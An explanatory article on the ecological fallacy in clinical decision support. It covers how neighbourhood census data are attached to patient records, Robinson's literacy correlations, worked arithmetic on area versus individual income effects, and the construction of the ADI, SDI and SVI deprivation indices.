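# The ecological fallacy in clinical decision support: using neighbourhood data to make predictions about individual patients

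## What the ecological fallacy is and how neighbourhood data reach a patient's record

The ecological fallacy is the error of concluding that a relationship or average found for groups, such as neighbourhoods, holds for the individuals in them. Statisticians call data "ecological" when each entry describes a group of people rather than one person. The fallacy matters in medicine because hospitals and software makers attach census figures for a patient's neighbourhood to the patient's record, and prediction tools then use those figures. Many of these tools are clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians or care managers patient-specific information, scores or recommendations, such as a warning that two drugs interact or an estimate of the chance that a patient will be back in hospital within a month.

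### From an address to a field in the record

Suppose a 58-year-old man with heart failure is about to go home from a hospital in North Carolina. A clerk recorded his street address when he arrived, but nobody asked about his income. *From Genes to Geography, from Cells to Community, from Biomolecules to Behaviors* (Davidson, Vashisht and Butte, 2022) reports that many electronic records lack social facts about the patient or hold them only in free-text notes. Software can still turn his address into something that looks like social information.

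*A data pipeline for secure extraction and sharing of social determinants* (Schappe, McElroy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Duke University's health system links neighbourhood data to patients' records. A program first puts the patient's address into a standard format. A geocoder then uses the Census Bureau's street files to convert the address into a point on the map. The program finds the census area that contains the point and uses that area's code to fetch the matching row from a table of 77 neighbourhood fields. Duke then removes identifying details because the data are for research across several hospitals. A hospital that wants the figures for care keeps them linked to the patient's name.

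Matching addresses to neighbourhoods works well but not perfectly. Duke's geocoder placed 97.8% of some 13,500 addresses of patients referred for abdominal transplants. It disagreed with Duke's existing commercial tool on the census tract for 4.6% of them and on the smaller block group for 6.7%, so the neighbourhood on file for roughly one patient in twenty depends on which program the hospital runs. Other teams use similar methods. Under the protocol in *Characterizing the neighborhood risk environment in multisite clinic-based cohort studies*, staff accept a near match only if it scores at least 85%. *Association of the child opportunity index with in-hospital mortality*, a study of children with sepsis, used the Census Bureau's online geocoder and joined each child's tract to an index made of 44 indicators.

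A census tract is a small, fairly permanent subdivision of a county used for statistics. The Census Bureau's *Geographic Terms and Concepts* gives its population as 1,200 to 8,000, with an optimum of 4,000. Each tract is divided into block groups, which have 600 to 3,000 people according to the Bureau's *Geography Program Glossary*. The first eleven digits of a block group's code identify the state, county and tract, and the twelfth identifies the block group.

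Some tools skip the geocoder and use the ZIP code, which every address already contains. The Postal Service introduced ZIP codes in 1963 to organise mail delivery, and each one amounts to a list of delivery points rather than an area. The Census Bureau's *ZIP Code Tabulation Areas (ZCTAs)* explains that, to publish statistics by ZIP code, the Bureau gives each census block the code that most of its addresses have. A household with a less common code on its block is therefore counted under a ZIP code other than its own. Ross-Driscoll, McElroy and Adler (2023) point out in *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation* that ZIP areas also tend to be more mixed than tracts, especially where many people live close together.

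The figures mostly come from the American Community Survey, a questionnaire that the Census Bureau sends to a sample of households all year round. One year's sample is too small to give reliable estimates for small places. According to slides from the Federal Depository Library Program, FDLP (2026), places with fewer than 20,000 people get only estimates that pool five years of answers. Every tract falls under that limit. The ACS Data Users Group's *2020-2024 ACS 5-Year Estimates Released January 29* (2026) reports that the current set uses answers from January 2020 to December 2024 and covers tracts in every table, but block groups only in some. If the man with heart failure goes home in December 2026, his tract's poverty figure will include households that answered nearly seven years earlier, some of which will have moved away.

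Newer figures may be delayed. The Census Bureau has held back the one-year results for 2025 to alter them under a Commerce Department order on privacy, according to *Heads Up*, from the advocacy group Coalition on Human Needs. The next five-year results also depend on the 2025 responses.

A hospital can store a single figure, such as the share of the tract's residents in poverty, or a deprivation index, which combines several figures into one score. The Area Deprivation Index ranks neighbourhoods by disadvantage in income, education and employment. The Social Vulnerability Index, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, reached commercial record systems some years ago. One leading vendor interviewed for *Incorporating Social Determinants of Health in Electronic Health Records* reported using it to inform clinicians about needs in the communities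 they serve. The number can appear in a field that a nurse reads or go directly into a model that nobody inspects. The man's block group might be at the 82nd percentile of deprivation nationally, and 30% of his tract's residents might be poor, but neither figure came from him.

### Robinson's literacy example

In the first half of the twentieth century, sociologists often had no data on individuals, so they correlated percentages for areas, such as the share of immigrants and the crime rate, and drew conclusions about individuals from the results. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, tested this practice with the 1930 US census, which had data on both areas and individuals. The census recorded race, birthplace and literacy for 97 million people aged ten and over.

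Robinson first computed each correlation using individual people as the data points. He then recomputed it using states or the Census Bureau's nine regions as the data points, with two percentages for each. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.

| Traits | Persons | States | Nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black and being illiterate | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born and being illiterate | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

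Race did not come close to determining literacy, despite the regional correlation of 0.946. By the census counts, about 16% of Black people were illiterate, against 3% of white people, so anyone who assumed that a Black resident of a high-illiteracy state was illiterate would have been wrong most of the time. The correlation also rose as the areas got larger, although the people were the same, and Robinson showed algebraically that merging small areas into larger ones generally has this effect.

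The foreign-birth row is more alarming because the correlation changes sign. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the United States, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. The usual explanation is that immigrants settled mainly in states where native-born people were well schooled. A 2011 correction showed that Robinson had used the wrong state data here. The corrected state-level correlation is about −0.46 instead of −0.526, which is still negative.

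The figures for a single region show where the trouble comes from. This is New England in Robinson's data, in thousands of people:

| | Black | White | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illiterate | 4 | 240 | 244 |
| Literate | 72 | 6,386 | 6,458 |
| All | 76 | 6,626 | 6,702 |

An area-level study has only the totals in the margins, which give one data point for New England, 1.1% Black and 3.6% illiterate. These totals don't determine the four inner numbers. The number of illiterate Black residents could be zero, in which case white illiteracy was 3.7%, or all 76,000, in which case it was 2.5%. Every value in between fits the margins equally well and gives the same data point. The census has the true count, 4,000, only because it recorded both race and literacy for each person.

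The same problem arises with a census tract. If 1,200 of its 4,000 residents are poor and 200 have heart failure, the number who are both poor and have heart failure could be anything from 0 to 200, and the published figures don't narrow the range. Robinson was writing about relations between two traits. The error made in clinics is usually simpler, treating the tract's poverty rate of 30% as a fact about one patient. Both errors use group totals to infer something that only data on individuals can show. The term "ecological fallacy" came later, in 1958.

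### The opposite error

Robinson concluded that area correlations cannot substitute for individual ones. Many readers went further and decided that only data on individuals were worth analysing. In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the 1930 census to show what an analysis of individual data alone leaves out. They fitted a multilevel model, which estimates differences between people and between states together. They used it to predict whether a person was illiterate from the person's race and birthplace and whether their state had Jim Crow laws that segregated its schools.

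The mix of people in each state did not account for the differences between states. Once the model allowed for those differences, the link between race or birthplace and illiteracy among individuals shrank considerably. States with segregated schooling had higher illiteracy among both Black and white residents, and the effect was larger for Black residents. Those states also differed from the others in other ways, such as poverty, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But an analyst who looked only at individuals would have attributed to race a difference that was partly due to where people had gone to school. According to a Harvard Medical School account of the reanalysis, the state figures needed to see this were in the same census volume, two pages after the ones Robinson used.

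The individualistic fallacy is explaining health or literacy by personal traits alone and ignoring people's surroundings. Parker and Spinnewijn (2026), in *Explaining the Atomistic versus Ecological Fallacies in SES-Health Gradients*, also call it the atomistic fallacy. The Harvard account includes an example from the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh that could lead to either fallacy. In the 1968 presidential election, the segregationist George Wallace did better in places with larger Black populations, but surveys showed that Black voters were less likely to support him. Other voters must have been more likely to support Wallace when they had more Black neighbours. Someone who used the area figures to infer how Black voters voted would have concluded the opposite of the truth, and someone who ignored the area would have missed what influenced white voters.

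The 82 in the heart failure patient's record may be useful even if the hospital learns his income, because he could be well off and still live three bus rides from a pharmacy.

### Three uses of the same number

Whether a neighbourhood figure involves the ecological fallacy depends on what someone does with it. Three uses cover nearly everything that happens in practice.

In stand-in use, which is the ecological fallacy itself, someone treats the area figure as if it were the patient's own trait. A care manager sees the 82 and writes "low income" in the notes, or a rule in the software ticks a box for financial strain. Bensken, McGrath and colleagues (2023) note in *Area-level social determinants of health and individual-level social risks* that area measures are often used as proxies for patients' own social risks. A group of transplant researchers warns in *Defining the Need for Causal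 Inference* that applying neighbourhood inferences to individuals can lead to harmful treatment decisions. Neighbourhoods are too mixed to support such inferences. Ross-Driscoll and colleagues cite Hyde Park in Chicago, where some residents are very poor and some very rich. In Dutch records covering 8.4 million people, Parker and Spinnewijn found that 88% of the variation in household income lay within neighbourhoods, even though those neighbourhoods have about a quarter of the population of a US tract.

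Context use treats the figure as a description of the patient's surroundings. The nurse reads that the man lives in a deprived area and asks how he will get his prescriptions, without assuming anything about his finances. *Comparison of Community-Level and Patient-Level Social Risk Data* calls this kind of information "community vital signs" and gives green space for walking and environmental factors that affect health as examples. This use does not involve the ecological fallacy, but the figure can still be out of date or belong to the wrong tract, and the man may spend most of his week somewhere else.

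Some figures suit context use better than others. Ross-Driscoll and colleagues distinguish derived measures, which summarise the residents (median income, the share in poverty), from integral measures, which describe the place itself (the number of dialysis clinics, the amount of green space). Unlike an integral measure, a derived measure has an obvious equivalent for the individual patient, such as their own income, so it is easily used as a stand-in. Deprivation indices consist largely of derived measures, which is one reason they cause problems in a patient's record, and Ross-Driscoll and colleagues suggest that researchers rely on them less.

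The hard case is predictor use, where the area figure goes into a model whose weights come from individual patients' outcomes. For example, a hospital might have records of 50,000 earlier discharges, each with the patient's age, diagnoses, area index and whether they came back within 30 days. Among patients otherwise like this man, 22 in 100 of those from highly deprived areas came back, compared with 16 in 100 of those from other areas, so the model estimates his risk at 22%.

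Using neighbourhood data as a predictor is not by itself an ecological fallacy. It does apply a group's rate to one person, but so does every clinical risk estimate, including one based on age alone. Robinson's case is a fallacy because the inner cells of the table are missing. The hospital has those cells, since each row of its data joins one patient's area to that patient's own readmission. The man lives in a deprived area, so he belongs to the group that the 22% describes.

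But the hospital has the inner cells for *living in a deprived area* and readmission, not for *being poor* and readmission, because nobody recorded who was poor. Someone who explains the 22% by saying that the man is at risk because he is poor is back to stand-in use, this time with a model's authority behind it. Saying that his neighbourhood causes the extra risk is no safer. The weight on the index combines the effect of the area with the effect of who lives there, and a model without data on personal income cannot separate the two. For the same reason, the weight cannot be applied to personal income. If the hospital later asks patients about their income and enters the answers in place of the area figure, the predictions will be wrong until someone refits the model.

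The model also adds the same amount for everyone in the block group. Two neighbours of the same age with the same diagnoses get the same 22%, even if one owns the building and the other is behind on the rent. That percentage can be correct on average for the pair but too high for the owner and too low for the tenant.

Published papers often use the term "ecological fallacy" loosely. Ross-Driscoll and colleagues note that researchers who use multilevel models, which can analyse individual and area data together without the fallacy, still list it as a limitation, and that the phrase has become shorthand for any unease about area data. A vendor's disclaimer that its score "may be subject to the ecological fallacy" is therefore not much help to a buyer. It is more useful to find out what the software does with the neighbourhood figure after the geocoder retrieves it, and what wording appears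 on the nurse's screen.

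## Working out how much a neighbourhood figure says about one resident

A buyer who knows how the software uses the neighbourhood figure still has to judge how much that figure can inform a prediction about one patient. Much of this is arithmetic, and some of it needs only the published totals for the tract.

### What the totals rule out

Suppose 30% of a tract's residents are poor and 20% have diabetes. A care manager has a poor patient from the tract and wants to know how common diabetes is among the tract's poor residents. Every resident with diabetes is either poor or not poor, so the tract's rate is a weighted average of two other rates:

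D = P × x + (1 − P) × z

D is the share of residents with diabetes (0.20) and P is the share in poverty (0.30). The diabetes rate is x among poor residents and z among everyone else. D and P come from published figures, which leaves one equation, D = Px + (1 − P)z, with two unknowns, x and z.

Both unknown rates must be between 0 and 1. If none of the poor residents has diabetes, all the cases are among the other 70%, whose rate is 0.20 ÷ 0.70, or 29%. If all the cases are among the poor residents, their rate is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 67%. The rate the care manager wants could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 67%.

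Duncan and Davis proposed limits of this kind in 1953, as McCartan and Kuriwaki (2025) recount in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*. In general, x is at least (D + P − 1) ÷ P and at most D ÷ P, and it can't fall below 0 or exceed 1. The range is narrow only when nearly everyone in the tract is alike. At the same diabetes rate, x must lie between 11% and 22% in a tract where 90% of people are poor, but it can be anything from 0 to 100% where 5% are poor.

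Data on more tracts would not narrow the range for this one, because each extra tract adds one equation and two unknowns. Analysts who want a single number have to add an assumption, usually that the rate among poor people is unrelated to how poor their area is. McCartan and Kuriwaki use air pollution to show how strong this assumption can be. Without further adjustment, it would mean that a low-income resident of Los Angeles and one of rural Montana breathe equally polluted air on average. The assumption also conflicts with attaching neighbourhood data to a patient's record on the grounds that neighbourhoods affect health.

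### Robinson's formula and the between-area share

The literacy correlations that grew from 0.203 for persons to 0.946 for regions follow from a formula in Robinson's paper. Huang (2026) proves an equivalent version in *A Unified Theory of Scale*. Slightly rewritten, it is:

r = √(s₁ × s₂) × r(areas) + √((1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂)) × r(within)

Here r is the correlation between two traits across all individuals, r(areas) is the correlation between the area averages, with each area weighted by its population, and r(within) is the pooled correlation among people who live in the same area. The terms s₁ and s₂ are the between-area shares of the two traits.

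The between-area share is the fraction of a trait's total variation that lies between areas rather than among residents of the same area. It runs from 0, when every area has the same average, to 1, when everyone in an area has the same value. For income, it is the variance of neighbourhood averages divided by the variance of individual incomes.

In Huang's example, 10% of the variation in each trait lies between areas. The two traits correlate at 0.9 across area averages and at 0.1 among people within an area. Adding the between-area part (0.1 × 0.9) to the within-area part (0.9 × 0.1) gives an individual correlation of 0.18, whereas someone with only the area data would see 0.9.

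Robinson wrote the formula with the area correlation on the left. He subtracted a term for the correlation within areas from the individual correlation, then divided the result by √(s₁ × s₂), which is usually small. His area correlations rose with the size of the areas because larger areas put more unlike people together, which lowers the between-area shares, s₁ and s₂, and so shrinks the divisor. The correlation within areas also rises, which works against this, but Robinson found that it matters less.

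The area correlation also depends on where the boundaries run. Huang simulated a region of 400 small units in which the individual correlation was 0.35, and grouped the units into 20 connected zones in different ways. The area correlation was −0.95 in one grouping, which a computer search had selected to produce such a result, and as high as 1.00 in others.

Real between-area shares tend to be small. In the Netherlands, 88% of income variation is within neighbourhoods, so the between-area share is 12%. For an index of chronic disease, Parker and Spinnewijn found a share of only 2%. Across municipalities, which are about the size of US counties, the two shares are 2% and less than 1%. With the neighbourhood shares, the formula gives √(0.12 × 0.02) ≈ 0.05, so even a perfect correlation between neighbourhood income and neighbourhood disease would contribute only about 0.05 to the correlation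 between individuals' income and disease.

We can also use the share to estimate how well a neighbourhood's average income predicts one resident's income. Suppose household incomes have a standard deviation of €20,000. A guess based only on the national average is then typically off by that much. Knowing the neighbourhood average removes 12% of the variance, but the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the typical error falls by only about 6%, to about €18,800.

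### Own income and neighbourhood income in one model

The Dutch records date from 2013 and cover residents aged 25 to 65 in about 13,300 neighbourhoods. The disease index weights each of a person's diagnosed chronic conditions by how much it raises the risk of death in old age. Because the records hold each person's own income as well as their address, an analyst can compare the results of using personal income, neighbourhood income, or both.

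Let H be a person's health, y the person's household income and m the average income in the neighbourhood. Leaving out a constant, the model is

H = b × y + c × m + e

where b is the own-income effect, c is the area effect, and e is everything else about the person. "Effect" here means a weight in a regression. It may or may not reflect a cause.

Suppose an analyst has only neighbourhood averages. Averaging the equation over the residents of one neighbourhood turns y into m and leaves m unchanged, because m is the same for all of them. Average health is therefore (b + c) × m plus the average of e, so the area-only slope is b + c, the sum of the two effects.

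Suppose the analyst has each person's income but no neighbourhood data. The slope of H on y is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of y. Substituting the model for H gives b + c × Cov(m, y) ÷ Var(y). Each income y equals the neighbourhood average m plus that person's distance from it. Those distances average zero in every neighbourhood, so they are uncorrelated with m, and Cov(m, y) equals Var(m). Var(m) ÷ Var(y) is the between-area share, s, so the individual-only slope is b + s × c, the own-income effect plus a small part of the area effect.

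Both steps assume that e is unrelated to either income. The Dutch estimates below are adjusted for age and sex. Each is the percentage fall in the disease index for every extra €1,000.

| Model | Own income | Neighbourhood income |
|---|---|---|
| Own income only | 0.257 | |
| Neighbourhood income only | | 0.623 |
| Both | 0.206 | 0.417 |
| Both, plus wealth, household type, work status and foreign birth | 0.060 | 0.202 |

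Applying the formulas to the third row gives the first two rows. The area-only slope should be 0.206 + 0.417 = 0.623. With a between-area share of 0.122, the individual-only slope should be 0.206 + 0.122 × 0.417 = 0.257. Huang's paper proves that the overall slope is an average of the between-area and within-area slopes, weighted by the between-area share. As another check, this average is 0.122 × 0.623 + 0.878 × 0.206, which is also 0.257.

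This agreement confirms the arithmetic but is not evidence that the model describes how neighbourhoods affect health. Fitting the regression by least squares makes these relations hold whenever the neighbourhood average covers the same people as the regression.

Using the area-only slope as the effect of personal income would overstate that effect by 142%. An extra €10,000 of income would seem to go with 6.2% less disease, when among individuals it goes with about 2.5% less. Most of the excess comes from c, and it is not clear what c measures. It could be clinics, air or the neighbours' habits, or personal advantages that one year's income misses and that cluster in the same places. In the last row of the table, adding four more facts about each person halves the area effect, which suggests that personal advantages explain at least part of c. Parker and Spinnewijn suspect that even the remaining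 0.202 includes the effect of personal factors that nobody recorded.

The two effects also don't add up to the area-only slope when the neighbourhood average covers different people from those being studied. Among 25 to 35-year-olds, the effects are 0.157 and 0.133, which sum to 0.290, but the area-only slope is 0.240. This is probably because the neighbourhood average includes older households, and young people's own incomes rise by less than a euro for each extra euro of that average. A hospital using census data has the same problem, because its patients from a tract are rarely a cross-section of the people who live there, so it can expect the sum to hold roughly at best.

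### The error for one resident

An area-only model predicts (b + c) × m for everyone in the neighbourhood. Subtracting that from the full model leaves

b × (y − m) + e

The c × m terms cancel, so the model's error for a resident, leaving aside e, is the own-income effect multiplied by the difference between that resident's income and the neighbourhood average.

Suppose two neighbours of the same age and sex live in an area where the average household income is €30,000. One has an income of €60,000 and the other €15,000. The area-only model gives both the same disease index. If the index falls by 0.206% for each extra €1,000 of a resident's own income, the first neighbour's expected index is about 6.2% lower than the prediction and the second's is about 3.1% higher. Errors like these cancel out across the neighbourhood, so comparing average predictions with average outcomes in each tract would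 not detect them.

With the same figures, if a hospital switched to personal incomes without refitting the model, the model would apply a weight of 0.623 to the richer neighbour's €60,000. The prediction would fall by 18.7% instead of 6.2%, three times as much as it should, and the software would appear to be working normally.

A model that uses only personal income also makes errors. For example, a household might earn the national average but live in a neighbourhood whose average income is €10,000 lower. If the area effect of 0.417 holds for them, their expected disease index is about 4.2% above the model's prediction. This error is the individualistic fallacy, and here it is as large as the area-only model's error for someone whose income is about €20,000 from the neighbourhood average.

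Both errors are small compared with e. Neighbourhood income alone explained 0.7% of the variation in disease between individuals, their own income explained 0.9%, and the two together explained 1.2%. Two people with the same income on the same street can differ greatly in health, and a clinical model gets most of its information about them from age, diagnoses and earlier admissions.

The worked examples also use a single b and a single c for everyone, which the Dutch data don't support. When Parker and Spinnewijn split people into tenths by own income and by neighbourhood income, the link between own income and disease was about twice as steep in the poorest neighbourhoods as in the richest. The disease index varied greatly with neighbourhood income among the poorest tenth of people, but very little among the richest tenth. A tool with one weight for the neighbourhood would therefore tend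 to add too much risk for a well-off patient in a poor area and too little for a poor patient there.

Parker and Spinnewijn think that poor people may be more vulnerable to bad surroundings, but caution that measurement error could produce the same pattern. The neighbourhood average may be a better guide to the circumstances of low-income households than to those of high-income ones. One year's income can be a poor measure of the circumstances of a student or someone between jobs, and for such people the address may provide information that the income figure does not. In the published abstract, they write only that the health of poorer households "appears" more sensitive to neighbourhood conditions.

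The gap between the area-only slope and the own-income slope was also wider among older residents. The slopes were 0.240 and 0.174 among 25 to 35-year-olds, and 0.875 and 0.300 among 55 to 65-year-olds. Parker and Spinnewijn point out that older residents have arguably had longer exposure to their surroundings, which may explain the difference. A neighbourhood weight estimated from working-age adults of all ages would be too small for a 58-year-old and too large for a 30-year-old.

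### American data that point the other way

Moss, Johnson and colleagues (2021) studied the same problem with American records in *Comparisons of individual- and area-level socioeconomic status as proxies for individual-level measures*. They compared the answers that about 3.5 million adults gave to the 2008 American Community Survey with the figures for each person's tract and county, and used death records to see who had died by the end of 2015. For income, they split both households and tracts into those above the US median and the rest.

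| | Tract income at or below the median | Tract income above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Household income at or below the median | 32% | 21% |
| Household income above the median | 17% | 30% |

Classifying people by tract income put 38% of them in the wrong half of the income distribution, 21% too high and 17% too low. A coin toss would have misplaced 50%. Among people with above-median incomes, 63% lived in an above-median tract, and among the rest, 60% lived in a tract at or below the median.

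Poverty is harder to guess, because only about one adult in ten was poor. About 49% of adults lived in tracts with above-median poverty, but only 7% of all adults both lived in such a tract and were poor themselves. Software that labelled everyone in those tracts as poor would be wrong about six of every seven people it flagged. It would also miss a third of the adults who were poor.

Moss and colleagues then reported odds ratios for death, where the odds are the number of people who died divided by the number who did not. People with above-median household incomes had 0.318 times the odds of dying that other people had. The ratio was 0.782 for people living in tracts with above-median incomes and 0.803 for those in counties with above-median incomes. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the area figures made the link between income and death look much weaker than it was for individuals.

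Misplacing 38% of people is enough to produce this drop. Suppose 10% of the lower-income half die within the period and the tract has no effect of its own. An odds ratio of 0.318 then puts deaths in the upper-income half at 3.4%. About 65% of people in lower-income tracts belong to the lower-income half, so 7.7% of people there die. In higher-income tracts, 41% belong to the lower-income half and 6.1% die. The odds ratio between the two kinds of tract is then 0.78, which matches the reported figure.

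That match does not rule out an effect of tracts on mortality, because the models adjusted for county population but not for age. Old people often have low incomes and are far more likely to die, so some of the difference in mortality by own income is due to age. Tract income is much less closely related to age. Adjusting for age would probably shrink the own-income difference and might leave some difference in mortality that tract income explains.

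Age probably also explains the strangest result. The odds of dying were 0.356 times as high for unemployed people as for other people, but 1.092 times as high for people in high-unemployment tracts as for people elsewhere. The association reverses, as it did with Robinson's immigrants. People looking for work tend to be younger than other adults, and few young people die within seven years. High-unemployment tracts have residents of all ages and often other hazards, and Moss and colleagues cite earlier work that names pollution as one of them. They advise extreme caution with any study that uses area employment figures in place of personal ones.

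### Why the two studies disagree

The Dutch study found that area data overstate the link between income and health, and the American one found that they understate it. Most of the disagreement comes from the units. Parker and Spinnewijn measured how much health changes per euro, whereas Moss and colleagues compared a high-income group with a low-income group. Average incomes vary much less between neighbourhoods than personal incomes do between people, so each euro of difference between neighbourhoods goes with a larger difference in health. But because high-income and low-income neighbourhoods differ less in income than high-income and low-income people do, comparing them shows a smaller gap in health.

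In the Dutch data, if household incomes again have a standard deviation of €20,000, neighbourhood averages have a standard deviation of √0.122 times that, or about €7,000. A household one standard deviation richer than average has 20 × 0.257, or about 5.1%, less disease. A neighbourhood one standard deviation richer than average has 7 × 0.623, or about 4.4%, less. The neighbourhood slope is 2.4 times as steep per euro, but the difference in disease per standard deviation is about 15% smaller.

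The American shortfall is much bigger than 15%. The missing age adjustment probably accounts for part of that. US tracts are also larger than Dutch neighbourhoods and probably mix incomes more. Splitting incomes into two halves also loses the difference between a tract slightly below the median and a very poor one.

The direction of the error depends on how the tool uses the neighbourhood figure. If the tool sorts patients into "deprived" and "not deprived", the groups will usually look more alike than if they were split by personal circumstances. If it multiplies a figure in dollars or percentage points by a weight, reading that weight as the effect of a patient's own income will usually overstate the effect.

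Grouping people by area can completely hide a difference between them. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Hacioglu-Hoke, Feler and Chylak (2025) compared the incomes that 150,000 US households reported with the median incomes of their ZIP codes, and the two differed by 35 to 75%. The retail spending of rich and poor households diverged from the middle of 2021 when the economists classified households by reported income, but not when they used ZIP code medians.

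Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for yes-or-no traits in *Monotone Ecological Inference*. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the gap in diabetes rates between poor people and everyone else from area totals alone. One method gives every resident their area's diabetes rate and compares the two groups. Another fits a line through the area figures and takes the difference between its values for an area where everyone is poor and an area where no one is. The first estimate equals the second multiplied by the between-area share of poverty, so it is always closer to zero. If being poor and living among poor people both push diabetes in the same direction, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

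This gives a narrower range than the limits that need no assumption. Elzayn and colleagues applied this method to Covid-19 vaccination by political party, using county totals. The estimated rate was between 61% and 81% for Democrats and between 33% and 56% for Republicans, and the range for the gap between the parties was about two-thirds narrower than the totals alone allow. They supported the assumption with individual records for about a million people, in which both associations had the same sign. The result still describes two large groups, so it would not help a nurse guess whether a particular Republican patient had been vaccinated.

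### Using an area figure in place of a missing personal one

Health researchers faced these problems long before hospitals did, because surveys often lacked data on income. Geronimus, Bound and Neidert (1995), in *On the Validity of Using Census Geocode Characteristics*, set out a statistical framework for the bias caused by replacing a personal figure with an area one. They tested it on two surveys that had both kinds of data, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics and the National Maternal and Infant Health Survey, with general health and infant deaths as the outcomes. The area figures usually exaggerated the effects of the personal characteristics. Soobader, LeClere and colleagues (2001) repeated the test on another national survey in *Using aggregate geographic data to proxy individual socioeconomic status*. The effects they estimated from tract and block group data were larger than those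 from individual data, but smaller than those from ZIP code data.

In the Dutch model, the area-only slope would equal the own-income effect if c were zero. The exaggeration comes from other differences between rich and poor areas, including differences in residents' personal traits. Variation in income within a neighbourhood makes predictions for individuals less precise, but it does not bias the slope.

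Geronimus and colleagues also found that area figures control less well for confounding, which is when the effect of one factor is mistaken for the effect of another. Suppose a prediction model includes a patient's type of insurance and the neighbourhood's average income, but not the patient's own income. Suppose also that, within any one neighbourhood, patients on public insurance earn €10,000 less than their neighbours. The neighbourhood average is the same for all of them, so it cannot account for that difference. Using the Dutch estimate of the effect of a person's own income, the model would attribute about 2.1% more disease to public insurance. A hospital could then believe that it had adjusted for income when most of the income difference between the two groups of patients remained.

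The size and direction of the bias varied between samples, so no standard factor converts an area weight into a personal one. A hospital that wants to know what its tool's neighbourhood weight represents would have to ask at least some of its patients about their incomes and refit the model with both the neighbourhood figure and personal income.

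## Choosing the index, the size of the area and the address match

Few hospitals ask patients about income before they start using a neighbourhood figure. The figure usually comes as a column labelled "ADI" or "SVI" in a vendor's file, after somebody has chosen an index, a size of area and a way of matching the patient's address to that area. Changing any of these choices can reclassify a patient from "deprived" to "not deprived" even though the patient's circumstances stay the same.

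### What the three main indices contain

Gopal Singh built the Area Deprivation Index in 2003 as a research tool for tracking inequalities in death rates. It used 17 measures of income, education, employment and housing from the 1990 census. A neighbourhood's score is the weighted sum of these measures. Singh set the weights by factor analysis, which looks for a single dimension underlying a set of correlated measures and calculates how closely each measure follows it. Most users now get the index from the Neighborhood Atlas, a University of Wisconsin website that gives almost every census block group a national percentile, with 100 the most deprived, and a rank in tenths within its state. The Center for Health Disparities Research offers the index to health systems and others for research, planning and policy (*About the Neighborhood Atlas and Area Deprivation Index (ADI)*).

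The Social Deprivation Index (SDI) is simpler. The Robert Graham Center, a family medicine policy institute, designed it to find areas that need more health care. According to the Center's *Social deprivation index (SDI)*, it combines the shares of people in poverty, adults with less than 12 years of schooling, working-age adults without a job, single-parent families, and households that rent, are overcrowded or have no car. The Center converts each measure into a rank from 1 to 100, then weights it by factor analysis. It started with 14 candidate measures and kept those that correlated above 0.60 with the shared dimension, which excluded the share of Black residents and the share of people in age groups with high medical needs. The Center publishes the SDI for counties, tracts, ZIP areas and primary care service areas, but not for block groups.

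The CDC and the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR) produce the Social Vulnerability Index to help officials plan shelters, supplies and evacuations for disasters. This purpose explains some of its 16 measures, such as the shares of residents who are over 65, are under 18, or live in mobile homes or group quarters. A model that already includes the patient's own age gains little from the neighbours' ages. *A Comparative Assessment of Measures of Area-Level Socio-Economic Status* (Franchi, Barreto and colleagues, 2024) found that the index predicted health outcomes slightly better at ZIP level, and about as well in smaller areas, without the shares of old people, children, minorities and people with limited English.

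The SVI has no fitted weights. Its makers rank every tract on each measure, add up the ranks and rank the totals. CDC/ATSDR's *SVI Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describes both the 16 measures and the four themes that group them as equally weighted. They can't both be equally weighted, because the racial and ethnic minority status theme has one measure and the others have five each. The published steps add up all 16 ranks, so minority status counts for a sixteenth of the total. Ng, Zhang and Kowal (2025), in *Validating the Social Vulnerability Index for alternative geographies in the United States*, describe ranking each theme again before adding, which would make it a quarter. A buyer whose vendor calculates the SVI should find out which method the vendor uses.

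All three indices rank places against one another, so a place's score depends on which others are in the comparison. In the 2018 SVI, Fulton County, which contains most of Atlanta, scored 0.27 among Georgia's counties and 0.53 among all US counties. A tract's rank can also change because other tracts changed, and CDC/ATSDR caution against comparing SVI editions. According to the National Cancer Institute (2022), an index that researchers build from local data may better show differences in income and home value where living costs are high.

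### The Neighborhood Atlas and home values

Singh's weights apply to standardised measures, which express each figure as a number of standard deviations above or below the national average so that dollars and percentages are on the same scale. The Neighborhood Atlas instead multiplies the same weights by the raw figures, such as 96,800 for a home value and 0.21 for a poverty rate.

The Atlas releases ranks but not the scores behind them, so Petterson (2023), in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, rebuilt the scores from census data. The rebuilt ranks correlated with the published ones at more than 0.9999. Petterson then calculated how much each measure contributes to the score of a neighbourhood at the 85th percentile of disadvantage on every measure.

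| Measure | Value | Share of raw score | Share of standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median home value | $96,800 | 64.1% | 4.5% |
| Median income | $36,854 | 34.7% | 7.8% |
| Median rent and median mortgage | $692 and $985 | 1.2% | 12.6% |
| The other 13 measures | | under 0.01% | about 75% |

With Singh's weights applied to raw figures, a rise in a neighbourhood's poverty rate from zero to 100% would change its score by 0.0977, the same amount as a $1.42 fall in its median home value. Petterson also built an index from income and home value alone, and its ranks were within one percentile point of the published ranks for all but one block group in the country.

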